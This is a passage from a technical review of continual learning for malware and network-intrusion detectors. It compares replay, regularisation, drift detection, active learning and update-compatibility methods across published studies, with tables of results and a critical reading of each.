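Engineers can also freeze the existing parameters and add new ones for each new task, which may be whole layers or small modules called adapters. *Adapter-Based Few-Shot Continual Learning for Malicious Packet Recognition* (2026) uses adapters to learn new classes of malicious network packets from few examples, without storing old examples.

If an old input still passes through exactly the same frozen parameters, its result can't change, which is a stronger guarantee than any penalty provides. But it is hard to choose which module should handle an input, because live traffic isn't labeled as an old or new kind of attack. A wrong choice can make the model miss an attack even though the right module is intact. The model also grows with every task.

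#### Averaging old and new parameters

A newer approach trains the model on the new data without restriction, then takes a weighted average of its parameters from before and after training. In the one-parameter example, the average of 0 and 1 with equal weights is 0.5, the same compromise as before. *FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026) chooses a different weight for each layer, moving a layer less of the way towards its new values if training changed it a lot. Averaging can fail if the loss is high at points between the two sets of parameters. Asadi, Han and colleagues measured the loss at such points and found a noticeable rise at the first update but little after that.

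### Tests on malware

Most of these methods came from image recognition research. Rahman, Wright and Coull tested 11 of them on malware in 2022. For the domain-incremental test, they used a year of Windows programs, divided by month, from an older version of the EMBER collection. For the class-incremental test, they took 337,035 malware samples from 100 families, trained a classifier on 50 families, then added five at a time. The table gives some of the methods' average accuracy over the updates.

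| Training method | Malicious or benign, monthly updates | Naming the family, growing list |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 93.1% | 26.6% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 92.8% | 8.4% |
| Learning without forgetting | 93.2% | 11.9% |
| Generative replay | 93.2% | 26.9% |
| Experience replay | 75.9% | 28.0% |
| iCaRL (stored examples plus distillation) | Not tested | 62.8% |
| Joint training on all data so far | 95.9% | 87.7% |

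In the family test, 10 of the 11 methods did about as badly as training on new data alone, or worse. Joint training reached 87.7% with the same kind of network, so the network was able to learn all the families together.

Much less forgetting occurred in the monthly test. Training on new data alone came within three percentage points of joint training's accuracy, probably because the data changed only moderately during that year. The gap is still large for a malware detector, since the error rate rises from 4.1% to 6.9%. None of the methods closed much of the gap, and two made accuracy far worse.

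Rahman and colleagues then tried a cruder method, keeping the whole archive and mixing a random part of it into each monthly update. With 1% of the old data, average accuracy was 93.9%, higher than any of the specialised methods had achieved. With 20%, it was 95.0%, compared with 96.4% for joint training in that experiment, and the expected training effort fell by half.

In later work, *MADAR*, Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) improved the choice of old examples to replay. They observed that a malware family rarely forms one neat cluster, so a few typical members represent it poorly. MADAR divides the replay budget among families and, within each family, chooses half typical samples and half outliers. It identifies the outliers with an algorithm that finds points easy to separate from the rest.

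MADAR's advantage over random selection is largest when few samples are replayed. On the Windows family test, versions of MADAR averaged between 66% and 68% with 100 replayed samples, compared with 52% for random selection. With 20,000 replayed samples, the best version of MADAR reached 86.2% and random selection reached 84.6%, while joint training reached 86.5%. In the yearly Android test, which only involves classifying apps as malicious or benign, MADAR and random selection both reached 96.9% with 50,000 replayed samples. Joint training used 680,000 samples and reached 97.3%.

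The pessimistic result of 2022 no longer holds for replay in general, though it does for several of the methods that Rahman and colleagues retested. In the monthly Windows test, experience replay fell from 81% to 70% when it had more memory, while random selection from the archive rose to 96%. Both procedures train on old examples, so the damage probably came from how experience replay selected or mixed them. An operator can't assume that a product protects against forgetting just because it uses replay.

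MADAR also saves less than its budget suggests, because it selects samples from a pool that contains every earlier dataset. Training uses fewer examples, but the whole pool still has to be stored.

FreeMOCA doesn't use an archive of old samples, and its results show that low forgetting doesn't guarantee high accuracy. On the same Windows families, its forgetting was only 0.6 percentage points, but its average accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 88.5% for joint training. It retained what it had learned but learned the families much less well than joint training did. Asadi and colleagues found that FreeMOCA beat 11 other methods, but they didn't compare it with MADAR. With 20,000 replayed samples, MADAR had come within a percentage point of joint training on these families, although it used a different network. FreeMOCA seems useful mainly when old samples are unavailable.

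### Tests on network intrusion

Ariffin and colleagues ran a class-incremental test on CICIDS2017, a public set of network flows with benign traffic and seven types of attack. The detector learned two classes at a time, and benign traffic appeared only in the first round. After the fourth round, a detector trained on new data alone had an accuracy of 0.52%, exactly the share of test flows belonging to the last two attack types, so it had apparently forgotten every other class, including benign traffic. EWC reached 3.2% and learning without forgetting 7.0%. Replay with 1% of each class's old flows reached at least 99.5%, close to the 99.97% of joint training.

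Ariffin and colleagues acknowledge that real networks never stop carrying normal traffic. When they included benign flows in every round, the detector trained only on new data finished with 77.1% accuracy. Despite this apparent recovery, it had probably still forgotten nearly all the earlier attacks, because benign traffic and the last two attack types together make up the same share of the test flows. EWC's accuracy was almost identical, while replay stayed above 99.6%. Someone who watched only overall accuracy could mistake a detector that misses most known attacks for a mediocre one.

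Banerjee and colleagues, at Uppsala University and Ericsson, studied the domain-incremental problem in simulated networks of small wireless devices that relay one another's messages. An attacker can disrupt the routes these messages take. In a blackhole attack, for example, a malicious device advertises a good route and then drops the traffic it attracts. The researchers simulated four attacks, each in three variants and four network sizes, producing 48 datasets. Their detector, a neural network for sequences, received 14 numbers a minute summarising the devices' routing messages. They trained it on the datasets one after another, in four different orders.

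The table shows average F1 scores after the last dataset for plain training on new data and three of the five methods tested.

| Attack | New data only | Replay | Elastic weight consolidation | Synaptic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackhole | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Flooding with routing requests | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| False route repairs | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Forcing poor routes | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

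Replay was best on every attack. Learning without forgetting and generative replay were no better than plain training on most of them.

Synaptic intelligence illustrates the stability-plasticity trade-off. Its performance on earlier datasets fell by an average of only 0.06 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for replay and more than 0.3 for plain training. But training on a new dataset improved its performance on that dataset by only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with about 0.31 for replay. On false route repairs, it had a lower F1 than plain training. Banerjee and colleagues call it a well-rounded alternative where storage is scarce, but that seems too favorable for a network where attackers change their methods, given how little it learned.

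The improvement from each dataset can include relearning as well as new learning. The 48 datasets are variations on four attacks, so a model that has forgotten an attack can score a large improvement by learning it again. The study has no jointly trained model for comparison, so replay's F1 of 0.64 on blackhole attacks could mean that it still forgot a good deal, or that those attacks are hard to detect from these 14 numbers even for a model trained on all the data.

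Training time also varied. Replay took roughly one and a half to two times as long to train as the fastest method, and EWC took about five times as long because it repeatedly recalculated the importance of parameters. The researchers ran simulations and did not measure memory or energy use on real devices.

### Attacks that come back

Forgetting old attacks is a problem because many of them return. *SEED* (2026) notes that individual malware samples soon become obsolete, while families and their characteristic features persist and reappear. In the Windows data behind MADAR, 551 of January's 913 families appeared again in February, along with 425 families absent from January's data. The Emotet family appeared in 11 of the 12 months.

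Attackers could also exploit forgetting. Rahman and colleagues describe a retrograde malware attack, in which an attacker waits until updates have made the detector forget an old threat, then releases it again. This takes less work than writing new malware. They demonstrate the forgetting that such an attack would depend on, but they don't report a real case.

Knapińska and Furdek (2026), in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, tested how detectors handle returning attacks, using recordings from a laboratory optical network. The six attacks included jamming signals and rapid squeezing of the fibre, which disturbs the light inside it. A static detector kept recognising the attack it had trained on but never learned the other five. A continually updated detector learned all six, but its accuracy dropped again whenever an earlier attack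 returned.

Their remedy brings back old data only when accuracy on the latest 100 readings falls below 90%. The program then replaces some benign readings in that batch with stored attack examples until half the batch is attacks. With this change, the detector recovered about 13.5 batches sooner on average. That is 1,350 readings, or more than 22 hours at one reading a minute per channel, the rate in the recordings. But measuring accuracy requires labelled readings, so somebody must already have found and labelled the attacks the detector missed.

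A simpler precaution is to keep the old detector running beside the new one and raise an alarm whenever either one does. This keeps every detection the old detector would have made, but also its false alarms. Knapińska and Furdek plan to combine static and updated models.

### When a detector should forget

Some old knowledge becomes wrong when the world changes. Suppose a waterworks replaces a pump that vibrated heavily with one that runs smoothly. If the anomaly detector continues to train on the old readings, it will treat heavy vibration as normal and may miss a fault or an attack on the new pump. Replaying examples that analysts mislabelled also preserves errors, so engineers should remove or correct those examples.

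Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection*, built a method around selective forgetting, called SSF. Each update has four steps:

1. A statistical test compares the detector's scores on new traffic with its scores on the stored examples. A large enough difference counts as drift.
2. The program looks for stored examples that still match the new scores, then for new examples that fill in what the stored ones can't represent.
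3. If there is drift, it discards all the stored examples that no longer match. People label a fixed number of the replacements, and the detector's own predictions supply any remaining labels. Without drift, it replaces only as many examples as people can label.
4. The detector trains on the refreshed store, with extra weight on new examples. It uses distillation to preserve old answers only if there was no drift.

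Zhang and colleagues tested SSF on two public intrusion datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, with correct labels for 1% of the new traffic. They compared it with a static model and five other continual-learning methods. On NSL-KDD, SSF was 90.5% accurate, compared with 86.5% for experience replay and 84.5% for the static model. The other four methods were less accurate than the static model, so updating with so few labels often reduced accuracy. SSF also caught 94.8% of attacks, compared with 83.5% for the static model, and had slightly better precision.

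The gain on UNSW-NB15 is harder to judge. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 90.3%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 99.2% to 93.9%. The false-alarm rate, inferred from the published scores, dropped from about 40% to 14%. SSF therefore missed about seven times as many attacks but raised far fewer false alarms. A 14% false-alarm rate would still overwhelm analysts on a real network. Raising the static model's alarm threshold might have had part of the same effect without retraining.

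Discarding old examples in bulk accounts for a small part of SSF's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues turned this step off, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on NSL-KDD and 1.0 on UNSW-NB15. It fell by 2.7 and 3.7 points when they replaced SSF's selection of examples with a random one. The scores also combine old and new attacks, so it's unclear from them whether the discarded examples included attacks that the detector then stopped recognising.

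SSF applies the same rule to normal and malicious examples, although the reasons for dropping them differ. Outdated normal data can teach a detector to accept readings that should now raise an alarm. Old attack examples usually don't cause this problem, and the attacks may return. For most sites, it seems sensible to let normal data expire when equipment or working practices change but to keep examples of confirmed attacks indefinitely, unless the behaviour they show has since become legitimate.

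### Whether full retraining is too expensive

Joint training beats or roughly matches continual learning in most of these tests. The usual argument against joint training is cost, which is convincing for a large antivirus company. Rahman and colleagues cite more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, and estimate that a classifier's training data could exceed a billion samples over its lifetime. Retraining on all of them for every update would be slow and expensive, even for a company with its own data centre.

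A single site has far less data. The SWaT water-treatment dataset has 51 signals. A plant that recorded that many every second would collect about 1.6 billion values a year, or 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Office networks produce more, but engineers can keep every confirmed attack and only a sample of the normal traffic.

Computing time doesn't look prohibitive either. Ariffin and colleagues call retraining from scratch infeasible for a security team, yet they ran all their experiments on one graphics card, including joint training on about 683,000 flows. Amalapuram and colleagues report training times of about four minutes to two hours for a replay method on six intrusion datasets. Full retraining could take several times longer because it usually goes through the data repeatedly. Even if it took ten times as long, it would finish in less than a day,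 which is acceptable for a model that a plant updates every few months.

Ariffin and colleagues also argue against retraining because labels are expensive and attacks go undetected while it runs. But retraining and continual learning both need labels for the new data, and the old data are already labeled. The existing detector can also stay in service until its replacement is ready. It will miss new attacks in the meantime, but hours of retraining add little to the delay if analysts need weeks to agree on the labels. Testing and approving the new version is likely to cost a plant more than the computing, and continual learning doesn't remove that work.

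For a single site that holds its own data, full retraining is therefore the better default. If it takes too long, replaying a fifth of the archive is a reasonable alternative. The case for continual learning is stronger when small devices must learn locally, when updates have to happen within minutes, or when privacy rules require the operator to delete old records.

A site that buys its detector usually doesn't have the vendor's training data, so it can't repeat the original training, however much computing power it has. If it updates the model on local traffic alone, it risks erasing the model's ability to recognise attacks that the vendor included in training but the site has never recorded. The vendor could supply old attack examples for replay, or retrain the model itself with data from the site. If it does neither, adjusting the alarm threshold may be the site's only choice.

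## Deciding when to update and what labels to trust

Before updating a detector, engineers have to decide whether the data have changed enough to justify it and which recent examples have labels they can trust. These decisions are linked because the most direct sign that a detector has got worse is a rising number of errors, and counting errors requires correct labels. Labels are scarce, so researchers have built drift tests that need no labels and training methods that need few or none.

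### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

Suppose an app store receives 10,000 apps a day. A detector flags every app that uses Android's accessibility service, which lets a program read the screen and press buttons for the user. All the malicious apps use this service, and so do a few benign ones, such as screen readers. The table gives figures per 1,000 apps for January and for two scenarios for July.

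| Per 1,000 apps | January | July, version A | July, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built with a certain graphics library | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Use the accessibility service | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Malicious apps among those 100 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong verdicts | 10 | 10 | 70 |

In version A, the inputs have changed a great deal, but the detector is as accurate as before because it ignores the graphics library. In version B, the inputs look exactly as they did in January, but the detector gives seven times as many wrong verdicts because most apps that use the service are now benign. A test that compares only the inputs would trigger a needless update in version A and miss the problem in version B.

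### A drift test that needs labels

Adaptive windowing, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, can track the error rate directly. The program keeps a list of recent verdicts, with 1 for each wrong one and 0 for each right one. As new entries arrive, it tries cutting the list into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part, and engineers can treat that as a signal to update. The list grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change. In the simplest version, the difference has to exceed

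ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of verdicts in the older and newer parts, n is their total, and δ is the false-signal risk that the engineers accept.

In version B the error rate rises from 1% to 7%. With δ at 5% and two parts of equal length, the test needs about 3,700 checked verdicts in each part before it detects a six-point gap. At 80 checks a day, the newer part would take 46 days to collect. A refined formula that accounts for errors being rare, combined with a long record from before the change, can cut the wait to under a week.

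The checked verdicts also have to be a random sample. If analysts check only the apps that the detector classified with low confidence, the error rate among those apps will be higher than the overall rate and may change when the overall rate does not. Engineers need to count errors on malicious apps separately, because the overall rate can hide missed malware.

### Drift tests that need no new labels

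Transcend, which Roberto Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, asks of each verdict how well the new app fits the class that the detector chose. It gives every app a nonconformity score, usually derived from the classifier's own output, that rises as the app looks less like known members of the class. It then compares the new app with stored examples whose labels are already known:

p = (stored examples of the class at least as unusual as the new app) / (all stored examples of the class)

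If the detector calls an app benign and only 8 of 1,000 stored benign apps are at least as unusual, the app's p-value is 0.008. Engineers use old labelled data to choose a cut-off for each class. If the p-value falls below the cut-off, the program rejects the verdict and sets the app aside for a person to examine. A growing share of rejected apps suggests drift. Similar calculations can also support a guaranteed error rate, but only under assumptions that drift tends to break.

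Because the score comes from the classifier, Transcend would probably not flag the graphics library in version A, which is an advantage over comparing raw inputs. It would not flag anything in version B either, since every app there resembles earlier ones.

In *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a practical drift test has to work without labels, because anyone who has analysed enough traffic to label it will already have noticed the drift. Their intrusion detector, DriftXpert, uses a neural network to turn each traffic flow into a short list of internal values. The drift test freezes this network, groups the values into clusters and periodically checks how far new traffic falls outside them. The system trains an updated model only when the test finds drift.

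A single linear layer connects the network's internal values to its final score: score = W·z + b, where z is the internal values and W the fixed weights. Zha and colleagues reason that the internal values and the score should therefore shift together. But when drift moves z by Δz, the score changes by W·Δz, which is zero if Δz is at right angles to W, so a large shift inside the network can leave every verdict unchanged. And if the same traffic should now get a different label, z doesn't change at all. Their definitions count such label changes as drift, but a test on z alone can't detect them.

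Input tests are still useful because they take little effort and give immediate results. A sensible approach would be to run random label checks when an input test raises an alarm, then use the error rate on those checks to decide whether to update. Some random checks should continue even when there is no alarm, or changes like version B will go unnoticed.

### The labelling bottleneck

*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 10,000 apps a day reach the Google Play Store. It puts the manual review capacity of an average company as a whole at 80 apps a day, so such a company could check fewer than one app in 100. Both estimates are several years old, and a large vendor may be able to review many more. Language models that examine apps, such as Moirae, could do some of this work, but with a false-alarm rate near 9% they would produce many wrong labels.

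Labels also arrive late, because antivirus companies may take weeks to agree on a new variant. If labels take three weeks to settle, an update on 1 July can use only apps from before about 10 June. By the end of July, the newest app in the detector's training data is about seven weeks old. The experiments on Android malware below mostly ignore this delay, because they give the detector each month's chosen labels before testing it on the next month's apps.

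### Choosing which apps to label

In active learning, the program chooses which examples analysts label. Chen, Ding and Wagner's CL-Malware (2023) trains a network to place similar apps close together, with members of the same malware family closest. For each new app, it treats the network's prediction as the true label and measures how badly the app then fits among its labelled neighbours. Analysts label the apps that fit worst, and training continues from the previous month's model.

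CITADEL, the Android system from Haque and colleagues, adds up three measures: the gap between the two class probabilities, the distance inside the network to the nearest labelled app, and the probability of the chosen class. With only two classes, the gap is twice the higher probability minus one, so the first and third measures become identical once the program rescales them to run from 0 to 1. CITADEL therefore in effect counts uncertainty twice and distance once.

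Haque and colleagues ran both systems with up to 400 labels a month. CITADEL began with labels for only 40% of its initial training apps. The table gives average F1 scores over the test months.

| Dataset | Test period | CL-Malware: no updates / 50 labels / 400 labels | CITADEL: no updates / 50 labels / 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| API Graph | July 2013–Dec 2018 | 60% / 89% / 92% | 67% / 90% / 94% |
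| Chen-AZ | July 2020–Dec 2021 | 48% / 70% / 76% | 59% / 73% / 83% |
| LAMDA | July 2014–Jan 2025 | 23% / 37% / 43% | 31% / 71% / 78% |
| MaMaDroid features | July 2014–Jan 2025 | 20% / 22% / 30% | 26% / 31% / 45% |

The first few labels help the most. On API Graph, 50 labels a month raised CL-Malware's score by 29 points, and another 350 a month added only three. Which apps are labeled also matters. With 400 labels a month on the same dataset, CITADEL reached 80% when it picked apps at random and 92% when it picked those with the smallest gap between class probabilities. The full system, which uses all three measures for choosing apps and an extra training objective, added about one more point.

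CITADEL's leads of one point on API Graph and seven on Chen-AZ are probably a better guide to what it adds than its 35-point lead on LAMDA. CL-Malware scored badly on LAMDA because it flagged about 90% of benign apps, and by 2025 it was flagging nearly everything. Two simpler classifiers, a support vector machine and a set of boosted decision trees, also ended with false-alarm rates near 92% after monthly updates. In the earlier LAMDA test, a LightGBM model, which also uses boosted trees, was never updated and wrongly flagged only 1.3% of benign apps in the later years. Since three different learning methods all flagged too many benign apps after retraining, the retraining procedure is a more likely cause than drift.

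### Training on the model's own verdicts

Self-training on the detector's own verdicts avoids the bottleneck, and CITADEL uses it for apps that analysts don't label. CITADEL randomly flips about 1% of an app's yes-or-no features and has the detector classify the result. If the detector is at least 95% confident, CITADEL makes another copy of the original app with about 5% of the features flipped and trains the detector to give that copy the same verdict.

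Haque and colleagues explain why this can help with drift. Suppose a malicious app has one feature that the detector associates with malware and another that was absent from its training data. If the random changes hide the familiar feature, the detector has to rely on the new one to reach the same verdict, so it learns to associate the new feature with malware too.

The same step does harm when the detector's prediction is wrong. If a new trojan poses as a PDF reader and the detector scores it as 97% likely to be benign, the program labels it benign and trains the network to associate its unfamiliar features with harmless apps. A second variant that previously scored 90% may now score 96%, cross the threshold and enter the training data as another benign example, and each addition makes the next one more likely. Analysts may never see this malware family, because active learning sends them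 the apps the detector classifies with low confidence.

Such an error can be hard to undo. In a logistic classifier, each training example pushes the score in proportion to the difference between its label and the predicted probability. If the classifier gives a malicious file a 3% probability of being malware, a wrong benign label pushes the score down with a strength of 0.03, and a correct label from an analyst pushes it up with a strength of 0.97. One correct label therefore offsets about 32 wrong ones at that probability, but a successful trojan family can have hundreds of variants that could be mislabeled.

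CITADEL's high threshold reduces the risk, and lowering it made the results worse. Haque and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping some of the training labels on API Graph. F1 fell from 93.5% to 91.3% with 10% of labels flipped and to 87.8% with 20%. It was still 70% with 90% flipped. A detector trained only on those labels would get most verdicts backwards, so correct labels must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the monthly updates. Random flips are a mild test because they scatter errors across all kinds of app, whereas self-training can mislabel a whole family in the same way. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to cause such errors deliberately.

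Analysts can look for confident errors by spending part of their time reviewing randomly chosen apps, including those the detector classifies with high confidence. With 20 random reviews a day, they would see about six members a month of a family that makes up 1% of all apps. For a family that makes up 0.1%, they would expect to see fewer than one a month. The same reviews give an unbiased estimate of the error rate, which adaptive windowing needs.

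### Deferring uncertain apps to an analyst

A detector can also defer, giving no verdict on an app. DRMD, from McFadden and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take. They trained it on the first year of each of two Android collections and tested it on the rest, with monthly budgets of 0 to 400 labels and 0 to 400 deferrals. The simpler version defers a fixed number of the most uncertain apps each month. The table gives this version's F1 averaged over time, with each app represented by 10,000 features.

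| Labels a month | Deferrals a month | Test years 2022–2023 | Test years 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.8% | 58.0% |
| 0 | 400 | 74.9% | 62.7% |
| 400 | 0 | 77.4% | 73.4% |
| 400 | 400 | 86.0% | 77.5% |

Deferral raises the score partly by sending the hardest apps to human reviewers. The newer collection has about 4,400 apps a month, so 400 deferrals are 9% of them. At 10,000 apps a day, the same share would give reviewers 900 apps a day at a company that can review 80. The number of training labels may not need to grow in the same way, since it probably depends more on how many new families appear than on the total number of apps.

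DRMD's advantage over ordinary classifiers varied widely. With no labels or deferrals, it scored 3.7 points below the best ordinary classifier on the newer collection. On the older one, it was 8.2 points behind with 400 labels and no deferrals. Its largest gain, 37 points, came with a much smaller set of 379 features, where the best ordinary classifier scored only 14%. McFadden and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

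In a second version, the program itself decides when to defer. A correct verdict earns points and a wrong one loses the same number, with larger amounts for malicious apps. If the program defers an app it would have classified correctly, it loses ten times the points the verdict would have earned. If it would have been wrong, it gains a tenth of the points it would have lost.

As printed, these rewards give the program no reason to defer, because reversing its verdict would always score higher. Reversing gets −1 and deferring −10 if the original verdict was right, compared with 1 and 0.1 if it was wrong. Yet the trained programs deferred between 80 and 655 apps a month on average, even with no added reward or penalty for deferring. Either the printed formula differs from the code, or the programs hadn't learned the best policy.

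This version also did badly when it deferred too few apps. McFadden and colleagues retrained it on the apps it deferred. With the highest penalty for deferring, on the older collection and with the larger feature set, it deferred fewer than three apps a month and scored 53.7%, compared with 58.9% for the same design without retraining. Adding other uncertain apps to reach 400 labels a month raised the score to 71.6%. A fixed labelling quota therefore seems safer than letting the number of deferrals determine how many labels the detector gets.

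### Learning only from traffic presumed normal

Anomaly detectors need no labelled attacks, but somebody has to make sure that the normal data they train on contain no attacks.

Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing (2025), in *CND-IDS*, combine a small clean set of normal traffic with an unlabelled stream that may contain attacks. At each update, the system works as follows:

1. It groups the unlabelled traffic into clusters.
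2. It treats a cluster as normal if at least one clean example falls into it, and as anomalous otherwise.
3. It trains a neural network to keep the two kinds of cluster apart in its internal values.
4. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method of compressing data, to the network's internal values for the clean examples. Traffic that this compression reproduces badly gets a high anomaly score.

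The clean set was 10% of each dataset's normal traffic, which for CICIDS2017 is about 227,000 flows. That is too many to check by hand, although an operator might certify them in bulk by recording traffic on an isolated network. The experiments also used attack labels to set the alarm threshold, by searching for the best F1 score.

Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing's later system, *ACORN-IDS* (2026), removed that dependence by setting the threshold two standard deviations above the average anomaly score of held-back clean traffic. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of normal traffic will raise an alarm, so a network with 10 million normal flows a day would have about 230,000 false alarms a day. ACORN-IDS also stores and replays old examples, and it takes in new clean data at every stage to follow changes in normal traffic.

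Li, Gungor and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the Android system, also called their detector CITADEL. Theirs is for traffic from internet-connected devices. They arrange each flow's features as a small image, hide 75% of it and train a network to fill in the gaps. A separate program then looks for flows whose internal values in the network lie in sparsely populated regions. This CITADEL trains only on benign traffic, which the researchers selected in their experiments using the datasets' own labels.

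It checks for drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 5,000 stored flows and 100,000 new ones, a gap of only about two percentage points in a single feature would be significant at the 5% level the researchers used, so the test could report drift almost constantly on a busy network.

The three studies divided existing datasets into four or five stages with different attacks or different clusters of traffic, rather than following traffic over calendar time.

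| System | Traffic that must be clean | Datasets | Average result | Simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CND-IDS | 10% of normal traffic, set aside at the start | 4 | F1 of 76.9% on current attacks | PCA alone: lower by a factor of 1.08 |
| ACORN-IDS | A small set at every stage | 5 | F1 of 57.2% on attacks from later stages | PCA: 55.6%; SLAD, another anomaly detector: 58.7% |
| CITADEL for device traffic | All training traffic | 6 | Area under the precision–recall curve of 70.6% | Local outlier factor with replay: 74.0% |

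The ACORN-IDS figures come from the test in which both normal traffic and attacks changed. For attacks that had already appeared in the unlabelled stream, its average F1 was 18% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method's, but for attacks that had not yet appeared, it did no better than SLAD refitted on clean data. The unlabelled stream therefore seems to help mainly with attacks it already contains.

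Li and colleagues report that their system, CITADEL, improves on an earlier system, VLAD, by up to 72.9%. That figure is the gap between how much each system's performance on old data changed after later training on one dataset. VLAD's performance fell by 48.4 points, while CITADEL's rose by 24.5. Their detection results over all stages of that dataset were much closer, at 49.7% for VLAD and 54.5% for CITADEL.

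The largest open question for CND-IDS and ACORN-IDS is how clean the "clean" data must be, because a single example can mark a whole cluster as normal. Neither study tested a clean set that contained attack traffic. If one flow in 10,000 in the supposedly clean traffic belongs to an undetected intrusion, a clean set of 10,000 flows has a 63% chance of containing at least one such flow. The system may then treat the whole cluster of similar attack traffic as normal and train the network to keep it close to legitimate traffic. ACORN-IDS could also store those examples with their wrong labels and replay them in later updates.

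The rule can also label harmless traffic as an attack. When a plant installs new equipment, the equipment's traffic may form a cluster with no clean example in it, and the system will train itself to treat that traffic as an attack until someone supplies a verified recording. An operator can plan for this by recording clean traffic while commissioning the equipment. It is much harder to rule out an intruder who was already inside the network during the recording.

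## Compatibility between the old model and the new one

Once engineers have trained an update on labels they trust, they have to decide whether it can replace the detector in service. A replacement has to meet two requirements, and a more accurate model can fail both. The new model must still get right what the old one got right, and it must work with the site's existing alarm thresholds, alert rules, data formats and hardware.

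### Negative and positive flips

A negative flip is an example that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is an example that the old model got wrong and the new model gets right. On a set of N examples:

negative flip rate = (number of negative flips) / N

positive flip rate = (number of positive flips) / N

The new model's accuracy equals the old model's accuracy, minus the negative flip rate, plus the positive flip rate. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on earlier data, so for two successive models:

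forgetting = negative flip rate − positive flip rate

This assumes that the old model had the best accuracy so far on those examples. A negative result means that accuracy rose.

Suppose an antivirus company keeps 10,000 malware samples for testing, and the old model catches 9,500 of them. Engineers have two candidate updates.

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Newly caught | 200 | 400 |
| No longer caught | 100 | 300 |
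| Total caught | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Negative flip rate | 1% | 3% |
| Positive flip rate | 2% | 4% |
| Forgetting | −1 point | −1 point |

Both updates have the same detection rate and the same forgetting, but update B stops detecting three times as many known threats. These losses are security regressions, meaning negative flips on malicious examples. Update B could still be the better choice if the 300 samples it lost are long obsolete and the 400 it gained are in circulation now. Engineers need the list of samples that flipped to judge this, because the totals don't show which samples were lost or gained.

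### Why a better model makes new mistakes

Training lowers the average loss, which does not depend on which examples the old model got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, meaning images the old copy got right and the new one got wrong, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images, even without new data or drift.

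*Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019) describes the same problem in an experiment at the security company FireEye. Krisiloff trained a decision-tree model on Windows files from January to August 2017, then retrained it with the September and October files that it had misclassified. On files from November and December, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new model made 246 errors that the old one had not. Judging by the published percentages, it also corrected about 700 of the old model's errors. The 246 new errors include both missed malware and false alarms, but Krisiloff doesn't say how many of each.

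### How much malware slips through after an update

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured security regression in detectors that learn continually. They used three datasets:

- ELSA has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious.
- TESSERACT has more than 230,000 apps from 2014 to 2018.
- AZ-Class has malware from 100 families, which a classifier learns to name ten families at a time.

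For the ELSA and TESSERACT datasets, the detectors were updated on three months of apps at a time, with a fifth of each period's apps held back for testing. After each update, the new model was compared with the previous one on the test apps from every period so far.

Their main detector was a small neural network using Drebin features, which record whether an app has particular characteristics. On ELSA they also tried a linear support vector machine and a second feature set, APIGraph, which adds relations between the system functions that apps call. Pairing each model with each feature set gave four detectors. A fifth, a larger neural network, took the sequence of instructions in each app as input.

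They trained the detectors on new data alone, on all data so far, and with five continual-learning methods: replay, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), synaptic intelligence, learning without forgetting, and A-GEM. A-GEM uses stored examples to steer each update away from changes that would interfere with earlier learning. The table gives the main detector's results on ELSA, with and without positive-congruent training (PCT), a method for reducing negative flips.

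| Training method | Malware lost per update | Malware caught | Lost, with PCT | Caught, with PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 1.05% | 83.7% |
| Replay | 2.76% | 83.2% | 1.00% | 81.9% |
| Learning without forgetting | 1.48% | 84.5% | 1.03% | 82.1% |
| EWC | 3.38% | 83.9% | 1.21% | 83.6% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 3.40% | 83.9% | 1.19% | 83.1% |
| A-GEM | 3.46% | 83.5% | 1.76% | 82.0% |
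| All data so far | 1.16% | 87.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

Ghiani and colleagues summarise their results as a regression of up to 3–6% of malware after an update, meaning that the old model detected these samples and the new one misses them. The upper end comes from the support vector machine, which lost 6.44% with synaptic intelligence and APIGraph features. The larger neural network lost more, 7.08%, when trained on new data alone. These percentages are shares of all the malware, including samples that the old model had already missed. A loss of 3.4% is about 4% of the malware that the old model caught.

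Benign apps flipped less often than malicious ones, at 0.48% per update for the main detector trained on new data alone. But ELSA has nine benign apps for every malicious one, so each update caused more new false alarms than new misses.

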